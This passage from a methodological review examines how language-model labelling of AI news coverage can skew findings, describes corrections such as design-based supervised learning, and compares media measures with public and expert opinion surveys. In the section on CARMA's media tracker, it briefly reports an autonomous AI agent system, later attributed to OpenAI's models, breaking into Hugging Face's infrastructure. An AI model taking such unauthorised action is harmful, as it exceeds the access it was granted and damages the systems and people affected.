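Newer models still make such errors. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, tested ten combinations of model and prompt, including some with GPT-5.5, on three data sets. In the data set of tweets by members of the US Congress, Republicans' tweets appeared less often uncivil than Democrats' when humans did the labelling, after adjusting for gender and chamber. They appeared more often uncivil with every one of the ten combinations, and eight of those results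 were statistically significant. But the best models came close to the human result for campaign advertisements, and GPT-5.5 did so for newspaper articles about political threats.

The models also tended to mislabel the same tweets. When Timoneda and Vallejo Vera compared pairs of generative models, an average of 52 per cent of the tweets mislabelled by either model were mislabelled by both. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 13 per cent. Taking a majority vote among the models therefore offers limited protection against these errors. RoBERTa, an older kind of model they trained on human-labelled examples, made different mistakes and gave nearly the same difference between the parties as the human labels.

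Lopsided errors are unlikely to explain the very large gap between the radical left and the right in the study of 33 parliaments, but they could much more easily produce an 11-percentage-point shift like the one on LessWrong.

### Correcting the conclusion with a random sample

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, proposed a correction called design-based supervised learning. People label a random sample of the texts, and the researcher uses their labels to correct the statistical result rather than each individual label. The method replaces every text's label with:

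corrected label = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

Here g is the predicted label, Y is the human label, and R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not. π is the probability that the text was chosen for human labelling. When R is 0, the second term is zero, so the formula can be calculated without a human label for that text.

Suppose a model marks 30 per cent of 10,000 articles as risk-framed. A researcher picks 500 of them at random for people to label, so each article's chance of being picked, π, is 0.05. In this sample the model marks 31 per cent and people mark 24 per cent. The model's false positives make up 10 per cent of the sample (50 articles) and its false negatives 3 per cent (15 articles).

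In the simplest version, g is the model's label. Most articles keep that label, either because nobody checked them or because the human coder agreed. For a false positive, the corrected label is 1 + (0 − 1)/0.05 = −19, and for a false negative it is 0 + (1 − 0)/0.05 = 20. These values make sense only when summed, because each article in the sample stands for 20 in the corpus. The false positives lower the model's total of 3,000 risk-framed articles by 50 × 20 = 1,000, and the false negatives raise it by 15 × 20 = 300. The corrected total is 2,300, or 23 per cent.

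The margin of error is about 3.2 percentage points, compared with 3.7 points if the researcher uses only the 500 human labels. The researcher could get the same modest improvement without the model by having people label roughly 180 more articles.

Egami and colleagues normally obtain g from a second program, trained on the human-labelled texts to predict a human label. The program predicts each text's label after training on other texts, so a text's own human label does not influence its prediction. In the example, the program could learn that people agree with only about two thirds of the model's risk labels, which would reduce the margin to about 2.8 points.

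If g is simply the model's label, the estimate is less precise than one from the human sample alone when the model mislabels more than p(1 − p) of the texts, where p is the true share. The limit is about 19 per cent if a quarter of articles are risk-framed, but only 2.9 per cent if 3 per cent of articles mention existential risk. In the second case, a researcher would get a more precise estimate by ignoring a model that was 96 per cent accurate. Measuring rare frames therefore requires either a very accurate model or many human labels.

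Unlike the correction for known error rates applied to the LessWrong figures, this method does not assume that a model's errors are constant over time. It requires the researcher to choose texts for human labelling at random, with a known probability for each. The probabilities can differ between texts, so the researcher could sample a larger share of articles from years with few of them. But labelling only the most recent or most difficult articles would make the correction invalid.

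Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 data sets. In one, a model labelled texts as misinformation or not with 78 per cent accuracy. The share of misinformation estimated from these labels alone was off by nine percentage points, and its 95 per cent confidence interval contained the true share less than 1 per cent of the time. When the method corrected the estimate using 100 human labels, the interval contained the true share 96 per cent of the time.

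### The price of a correction

The correction reduces false findings of change but makes real changes harder to detect. Suppose the 10,000 articles are split equally between two years, and humans label 250 from each year. Without the correction, the margin of error for the change between the years is 1.8 points. If the model's false positives rise by three points because journalists start using new words, an uncorrected study would wrongly report a significant increase about nine times in ten. The correction prevents most of these errors but widens the margin to about 6.4 points, so the study would detect a real increase of five points only about one time in three.

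Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using human labels and found the same trade-off between false positives and false negatives. Simply replacing some machine labels with human ones left the false positive rate at 30 per cent or more. Corrections such as design-based supervised learning reduced that rate sharply but raised the false negative rate by up to 60 percentage points.

Human labels alone often worked better than methods that used a language model. A sample of 100 human-labelled texts gave a false positive rate of about 10 per cent, and a sample of 1,000 lowered the overall risk to about 20 per cent, lower than with any of those methods. When people could label only very few texts, however, adding labels from a strong model reduced the overall risk.

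Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that the correction also removed the false party difference in the congressional tweets, but estimates that used generative models' labels were less precise than those based on human labels alone. Using only human labels for a tenth of the tweets gave a confidence interval 0.25 wide. Adding the best generative model's labels and correcting them widened it to 0.30, and the worst model's labels widened it to 0.46. A combination of three models that anyone can download matched the precision of the human labels alone.

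### Whether human labels should count as the truth

There is a case against replacing human coders even if some models are accurate. In *Large Language Models* (2025), the economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan argue that researchers who use a model to measure a concept need to combine its output with other data to draw valid conclusions. In the paper's first version (2024), they told researchers who could not collect validation data not to use a model at all.

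Models still fail at some specialist tasks. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) tested them on comments about computer security. The models generally could not match human annotators, even though the test used only comments on which people had agreed.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, object to treating human labels as the truth. They took one concept from each of 14 political science studies and labelled 100 texts per study themselves, without discussing difficult cases. They then gave 13 models the same instructions.

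For the seven concepts on which the three researchers agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and all but one of the models had an alpha with them between 0.47 and 0.64. For the other seven concepts, the researchers' alpha was only 0.28, and the same models' alpha with them was between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also disagreed most with each other on the texts that divided the researchers. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified one codebook, the researchers' alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and agreement with most recent models rose too. Many apparent model errors may therefore result from vague rules or ambiguous texts.

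The human level of agreement was a low standard, however, because the researchers had no training in the specific tasks. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that trained coders would probably have agreed more. A model can also match people's level of agreement and still lead to different conclusions. For example, two coders can each disagree with a third on 10 per cent of articles, but if one disagrees at random and the other mostly on articles from conservative newspapers, only the second would create a false difference between newspapers.

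Ambiguity is a less likely explanation for the models' errors where Baumann and colleagues had labels from several people, because they removed any text those people disagreed on. But many of their tasks had only one human label per text, and some of those labels may be debatable.

A bigger gap is that Baumann and colleagues did not compare the models with a second team of human coders. Two human teams using the same codebook would also sometimes reach different conclusions, and unless we know how often, it is hard to say how much of the 31 per cent risk comes from using a model. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera make a similar criticism of an earlier study that compared several models with a single pool of online workers.

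Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range when texts are ambiguous. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 articles could reasonably be labelled either way, and that 2,000 of the others clearly have a risk frame. The share of articles with a risk frame is between 20 per cent, if none of the ambiguous articles count, and 30 per cent, if they all do. If the range for the following year is 25 to 35 per cent, the study has not established an increase, because the two ranges overlap.

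Judging the ambiguity of every article would take too long, so people judge a random sample, and disagreement between models serves as a guide for the rest. Disagreement can miss texts on which all the models make the same mistake. All five of the best generative combinations gave the wrong label to the same 10 per cent of the congressional tweets. The random sample is meant to correct for such cases, but a small sample would do so imprecisely.

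*Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2025) proposes a way to check a model's labels when there are no reliable human labels to compare them with. A language model uses a passage's labels to try to write a passage with the same meaning. Success would show that the labels preserve information about the original passage. It would be weaker evidence that a category called "existential risk" matches what a researcher means by the term.

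### Committing to a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, normally stops them from choosing a method because of its results. It works less well with language models, because a researcher can privately try many prompts on an existing model and then preregister the one that gives the desired answer. Statistical corrections don't prevent this, since the researcher can still choose which corrected result to report.

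Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers preregister their prompt, settings, analysis and model eligibility rules, then use the first eligible model released afterwards. In the period the study covers, the median wait would have been about ten days.

One study tested 20 language models with 11 combinations of prompt and settings on two tasks with known answers. In one task, the models looked for AI-written text in 100 peer reviews from 2020, before such models were widely available. In the other, they judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the later day was the correct answer about half the time. Combinations that gave a false result with one model did not give one with the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries.

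Chance may explain much of these success rates. In the diary task, a model produced a "false result" if it chose the later day for at least 53 per cent of the pairs. Someone tossing a coin for 100 pairs would reach that level about 31 per cent of the time, and so would fail to repeat it 69 per cent of the time, close to the 73 per cent that the researchers report. They deliberately set the threshold low to detect small manipulations, but only two results reached the 59 per cent that an ordinary significance test would require. The proposal is still sensible, because nobody can tune a prompt to a model that has not been released.

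The tests also give some evidence that newer models are harder to manipulate, at least on an easy task. In the peer review task, Thomas and colleagues counted a result as false if a model marked 3 per cent or more of the reviews as AI-written. None of the five newest models, released in April and May 2026, reached that threshold with any combination that gave usable answers.

Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers preregister their choices, report every combination of model and prompt they try, and show how the results vary between them. They also advise using the most capable models and being especially cautious about results near the significance threshold. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera add that researchers should disclose the exact model version, the date they used it, the full prompt, the settings and the number of runs.

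Even full disclosure may not allow others to repeat a study. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, point out that companies regularly retire their models, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* warns that companies may also change models without notice. Researchers can avoid both problems by using a downloadable model and keeping a copy. The guide also notes that having people label all the texts can be cheaper for a small project.

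## Comparing text measures with surveys of the public and of experts

Fast and Horvitz had no series of opinion polls to compare with their articles from *The New York Times*. The United States now has one that goes back to 2021. But survey answers depend on who takes part and how the pollster words the question, so a mismatch between texts and polls does not always mean the text measure is wrong.

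### Six waves of one question

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, regularly asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The table gives percentages from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, aged 18–29 | More concerned, aged 50–64 |
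|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 41 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 43 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 59 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 56 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 52 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 47 |

Almost all of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, and the overall level has barely changed since. But after 2023, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. A study of a newspaper with older readers and a study of a site popular with students could therefore find opposite trends, and each could match the views of its own audience.

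Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, notes that Pew's 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition. The wording and definition hardly matter for the trend, because the 2022 result was almost the same and the jump came a year later.

Roser compares recent surveys by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos, which all drew their samples at random, and leaves out polls of volunteers who sign up online. Such polls can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3 per cent in Pew's random sample.

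More people were negative than positive about AI in all five surveys, but the size of the gap depends on which answers the survey offers. Pew offers a middle answer, and 52 per cent of people were more concerned while 9 per cent were more excited. Quinnipiac offers only more harm or more good, and in March 2026, 55 per cent chose harm and 34 per cent chose good. The negative shares are close, but the positive share is almost four times as high in Quinnipiac's survey as in Pew's. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, most Americans call AI's present impact on society mixed, while 35 per cent call it negative and 10 per cent call it positive.

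Some survey questions do draw more positive than negative answers. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) asked about using AI in science and technology, and 45 per cent agreed that it would make life better for the average person, while 35 per cent agreed that it would make life worse. But in the same survey, 70 per cent expected harmful unintended outcomes and 52 per cent expected valuable ones. Questions that mention science may make people think of medicine, while questions about "daily life" may make them think of a customer service chatbot.

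Americans are more consistent about the pace of AI. In late September, AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults, and 64 per cent said that AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found almost the same share, 63 per cent, in February. Pew also offered "not sure", which 16 per cent chose, and only 19 per cent said "about right" and 2 per cent "too slowly". If opinion did not change between the two surveys, almost everyone who chose "not sure" would otherwise have said "about right" or "too slowly".

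Eileen Yam of Pew told the podcast 80,000 Hours that up to about a fifth of people choose "not sure" on some AI questions. Text measures have no equivalent of this answer, because people with no opinion about AI rarely write articles about it.

### Trends that disagree

Other pollsters have found different trends from Pew's. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026. The share expecting more good fell by only four points, while the share with no opinion fell by seven, so the rise may be partly due to undecided people forming an opinion.

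Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes improved for two years, then became less favourable in 2026. According to Semafor, the share of adults who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31 per cent to nearly 40 per cent in a year. Pew's total stayed almost unchanged throughout.

These differences make it too easy to confirm a text measure. If a score for news coverage stayed level from 2023 to 2026, its designers could cite Pew, and if it improved and then worsened, they could cite Gallup. It would be safest to choose the poll question before looking at either trend.

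A short series is also easy to match by accident. Pew's six figures for "more concerned" have a correlation of 0.82 with the calendar year, so a text measure that rose by the same amount every year would seem to follow public opinion closely. Comparing yearly changes is a harder test, because to pass it a measure would have to jump in 2023 and then barely change.

### From 73 per cent to 6

Public concern about extinction can look large or small depending on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". It found 38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, or 73 per cent in all. But because the question asks about what "could potentially" happen, someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a hundred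 could honestly answer that they are somewhat concerned.

YouGov asked people how concerned they were that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race, and 41 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. AI is a technology, so this figure should logically be at least as high as one for AI. It is probably lower because "will cause" is a stronger claim than "could potentially threaten", and because the question doesn't mention AI. YouGov's respondents are also volunteers.

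*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent said AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6 per cent of respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction likely but did not name AI, so fewer than one in ten of those who thought it likely named AI as a top issue.

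Voters who don't name AI as a priority may still care about it. They may be naming the issues they want politicians to deal with this year, or the ones that affect their own bills. Views about jobs show a similar contrast. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 70 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 per cent of people in work were concerned about losing their own.

The 6 per cent may be more useful than the 73 per cent for comparison with news, because an editor choosing front-page stories ranks subjects against each other, much as those voters did. Allaham and colleagues found existential risk in 2.8 per cent of the AI articles they downloaded, and the 73 per cent does not show that newspapers were ignoring their readers' main worry.

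### What AI researchers say

Surveys of experts vary just as much. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the best-known series asked people who had published at leading AI conferences for forecasts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report 738 responses in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, when they expanded the survey from two venues to six. The response rate fell from 21 per cent in 2016 to 17 per cent in 2022 and 15 per cent in 2023.

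In the first wave, the researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date was 2060 in the second wave and 2047 in the third. The forecast therefore hardly changed over the six years between the first two waves, then moved 13 years earlier in the year between the second and third, when ChatGPT was released.

Wording had an even larger effect. Half of the respondents estimated the probability that machines would reach this level by specified years, and the other half estimated the year for specified probabilities. In 2023 the 50 per cent point was 34 years away in the first format and 17 years away in the second. The date was about 70 years later when the question was about automating all occupations instead of all tasks. Each wave used the same formats, so the change between waves is more trustworthy than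 any one date.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023 the median estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 per cent, and the mean was 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. A separate random group was asked about extinction through humans' inability to control AI and gave a median of 10 per cent. These answers can't be consistent, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Spelling out the cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

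Most of these researchers would also be hard to label as optimists or pessimists. Sixty-eight per cent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48 per cent of those optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes. About a third of the whole sample therefore held both views. If one of them said so in an interview, a coder with three labels would have to ignore one of the two views.

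O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for probabilities of catastrophe. They point out that an organisation concerned with existential risk ran the earlier surveys, and argue that forecasts hide how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. In June and July 2024 they instead asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

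The 3 per cent is consistent with the earlier survey's median of 5 per cent, although O'Donovan and colleagues present it as a corrective to the attention given to extinction. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry most about fake news, which already exists. A further 4 per cent named the separate category of alignment and control, and some of them may also have had catastrophe in mind.

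The answers were also text that the researchers had to code. A topic model proved unhelpful, so they sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories. Some of these categories were hard to tell apart. Their example of "misuse", meaning incorrect or inappropriate use, is an answer about AI "in the wrong hands", which could just as easily be malicious use.

The survey was sent to 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers. The stated response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but only 5.3 per cent finished it. The analysis covers 4,260 responses, or 4.3 per cent of those invited. Researchers who care about the social effects of AI may have been more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues checked for this bias in their own survey and found that most groups responded at similar rates, but the most worried members of each group could still have been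 more likely to reply.

The audience at a public event on existential risk at Harvard University was an extreme case of self-selection. Organisers asked them nearly the same extinction question, and their median answer before the event was about 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' median.

Experts are more hopeful than the public in every comparison. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew surveyed 1,013 American experts, found mainly through AI conferences, and 5,410 other adults in 2024. It found that 47 per cent of the experts and 11 per cent of the public were more excited than concerned about AI, and that 56 per cent of the experts and 17 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Both groups wanted more regulation.

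O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared their results with a 2023 survey of the British public. Only 9 per cent of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 per cent of the public. But the two groups chose the same three leading harms from a list: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They disagreed mostly about the benefits. More than a third of the public said AI could not improve people's lives, but fewer than 1 per cent of researchers said so.

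All of these expert surveys date from 2024 or earlier, and AI has advanced a lot since. When a forum user asked for newer results (AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*), Grace replied in July 2025 that results from a 2024 wave "should be out soon". The 2023 wave appears to be the latest in the series with full published results, so we can't yet tell from the series how researchers' fears have changed since then.

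### Where coverage and opinion agree

Text measures and polls agree most closely about 2023. Talk of AI as a danger became much more common in the news articles Ryazanov and colleagues studied after ChatGPT's release, and the share of people who told Pew they were "more concerned than excited" about AI rose by 14 percentage points between its 2022 and 2023 surveys. The same events could have caused both changes, so this doesn't show that news coverage changed people's minds.

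Text measures and surveys also roughly agree about differences between countries. Piper and Pearman found North American news more negative about AI than news from China, India or the Middle East. In Ipsos' 2026 survey of 32 countries, people in North America and Europe were more nervous about AI, and people in Asia and Latin America were more excited.

Most of the newspaper studies found more favourable than unfavourable coverage overall, while most American polls find more unfavourable than favourable opinions. Piper and Pearman's North American sample is an exception.

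Text measures can differ from public surveys partly because the press quotes people who are unlike the public. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis 2026), a report on the first half of the year for the media-monitoring firm CARMA, finds that chief executives made up almost half of the commentators in AI coverage and produced its most positive stories, but were among the sources that people trusted least. Quinnipiac's September poll likewise found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A count of hopeful statements in the news may therefore rise because companies are announcing more products, even if readers discount what the companies say. Similarly, the mix of hopeful and gloomy conclusions on the Lex Fridman podcast depends on whom the host invites.

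### Fear overtakes excitement in CARMA's tracker

CARMA sells media analysis to companies and public relations departments. Its report on July to September 2026 covers 3,481 articles from 500 leading outlets in 44 markets. *AI Reputation in Media* (Doglu, 2026) gives the report's main finding, that fear and concern overtook excitement for the first time, by 38 to 32 per cent. These percentages are shares of the "emotional signals" in September's coverage, not of the 3,481 articles.

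| Measure | Earlier | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive coverage | 47% (January–June 2026) | 32% |
| Balanced coverage | 12% (January–June 2026) | 32% |
| AI framed as an opportunity | 72% (2025) | 59% |
| AI framed as risk or harm | 28% (2025) | 41% |

The headline makes the shift sound more hostile than the other figures do. Opportunity still led risk by 18 points. Positive coverage fell by 15 points, but balanced coverage rose by 20 points, so all other coverage, including negative, fell from 41 to 36 per cent of the total.

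Doglu links the change to a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed in July that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. Newspapers can publish many articles about an event like this over several weeks, while a poll counts each person's answer once. But the breach can't easily explain the whole fall. If no article about it was positive and other coverage had stayed 47 per cent positive, almost a third of all articles would have had to be about the breach to bring the total down to 32 per cent.

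CARMA's method leaves room for other explanations of its results. Its list of study parameters includes the outlets, markets and dates, but not who or what labels an article or how often coders agree. The 3,481 articles come to about seven per outlet in three months. Large newspapers publish far more than that about AI, so CARMA must have selected from a bigger collection, and a different selection rule might have changed the result. "Balanced" coverage almost tripled between one report and the next, which could reflect a change in the news or in how coders used the label.

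American polls moved less over the same period. In Quinnipiac's surveys, the share answering "more harm than good" went from 55 per cent in March to 53 in September, while "more good than harm" stayed at 34. The share of Americans who thought AI was developing too fast was also almost the same in Pew's February survey as in September, although a different pollster asked the question in September. However, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported growing worry in the same month. CARMA's sample is global and these polls are American, so they don't show that its tracker is wrong, but they do suggest that coverage can change sharply without a sharp change in general attitudes.

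CARMA also ran its own survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries for the report on the first half of 2026. Public trust in AI rose from 26 per cent in 2025 to 30 per cent, while signs of trust in AI declined in media coverage. It is rare for one organisation to measure both. Sanchis suggests that people were responding to their own experience of using AI rather than to headlines.

Elsewhere in the same report, however, Sanchis links the rise in public trust to a growing media narrative of AI as "a trusted partner". The evidence for both explanations is weak. With only two years of data, public trust was bound to move either with or against any given media measure, and among 16 media narratives and several emotions, some will always fit the change in trust.

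### Frames in texts and in people's accounts

Interviews can show how people use the frames that researchers find in texts. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) combines topic models of millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts with 57 interviews of AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. The topic models grouped texts using word embeddings rather than word counts. The researchers read the texts most typical of each topic, then asked the interviewees what the topics meant to them and how the topics were changing.

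The study describes three debates about AI. The debate about method contrasts AI that experts design from the top down with AI whose abilities emerge as developers add computing power. The debate about mind is over whether an AI system is a tool or something more like a colleague or companion. The debate about morality is mainly over whether to slow AI development or speed it up. The study uses "frame" more broadly than Entman does, for the way people interpret the world as well as for something in a text.

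Positions in these debates don't correspond to positions on a scale from optimism to alarm. A person who regards AI as a humanlike mind can be delighted or horrified by it. The debate about method resembles the division that Truong and colleagues found among podcast guests.

Polls also cover the debate about speed. A count of texts that call for slower development would match AP-NORC's question much better than a sentiment score would. The study can't be used for this comparison because it was designed to build a theory rather than test a hypothesis, and because its interviewees were professionals, whose opinions of AI tend to differ from the public's.

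The interviewees also described difficulties that a questionnaire could easily miss, such as keeping up with the news, explaining AI to relatives and deciding who is responsible when AI causes harm. Pollsters avoid some of these difficulties by keeping their questions simple. Yam said that Pew would not use terms like "algorithmic bias" in a survey of the public, so an article about biased algorithms and a poll about "fairness" may concern the same worry but use different words.

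### Whether warnings of extinction distract people

Some critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. Studies of texts can make this seem unavoidable because shares of coverage have to add up to 100 per cent, but people can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about current harms.

Hoes and Gilardi tested the argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then measured how concerned participants were about different risks.

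Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. The experiment is better evidence that coverage can influence opinion than any comparison of trends in coverage and opinion, because the researchers decided who saw which headlines.

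The experiments measured reactions to a few headlines, and months of coverage might have a different effect. They also measured concern, and people can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another. A legislature's time is limited, so a committee that holds six hearings on extinction may hold fewer on privacy, even if its members are as worried about privacy as before.
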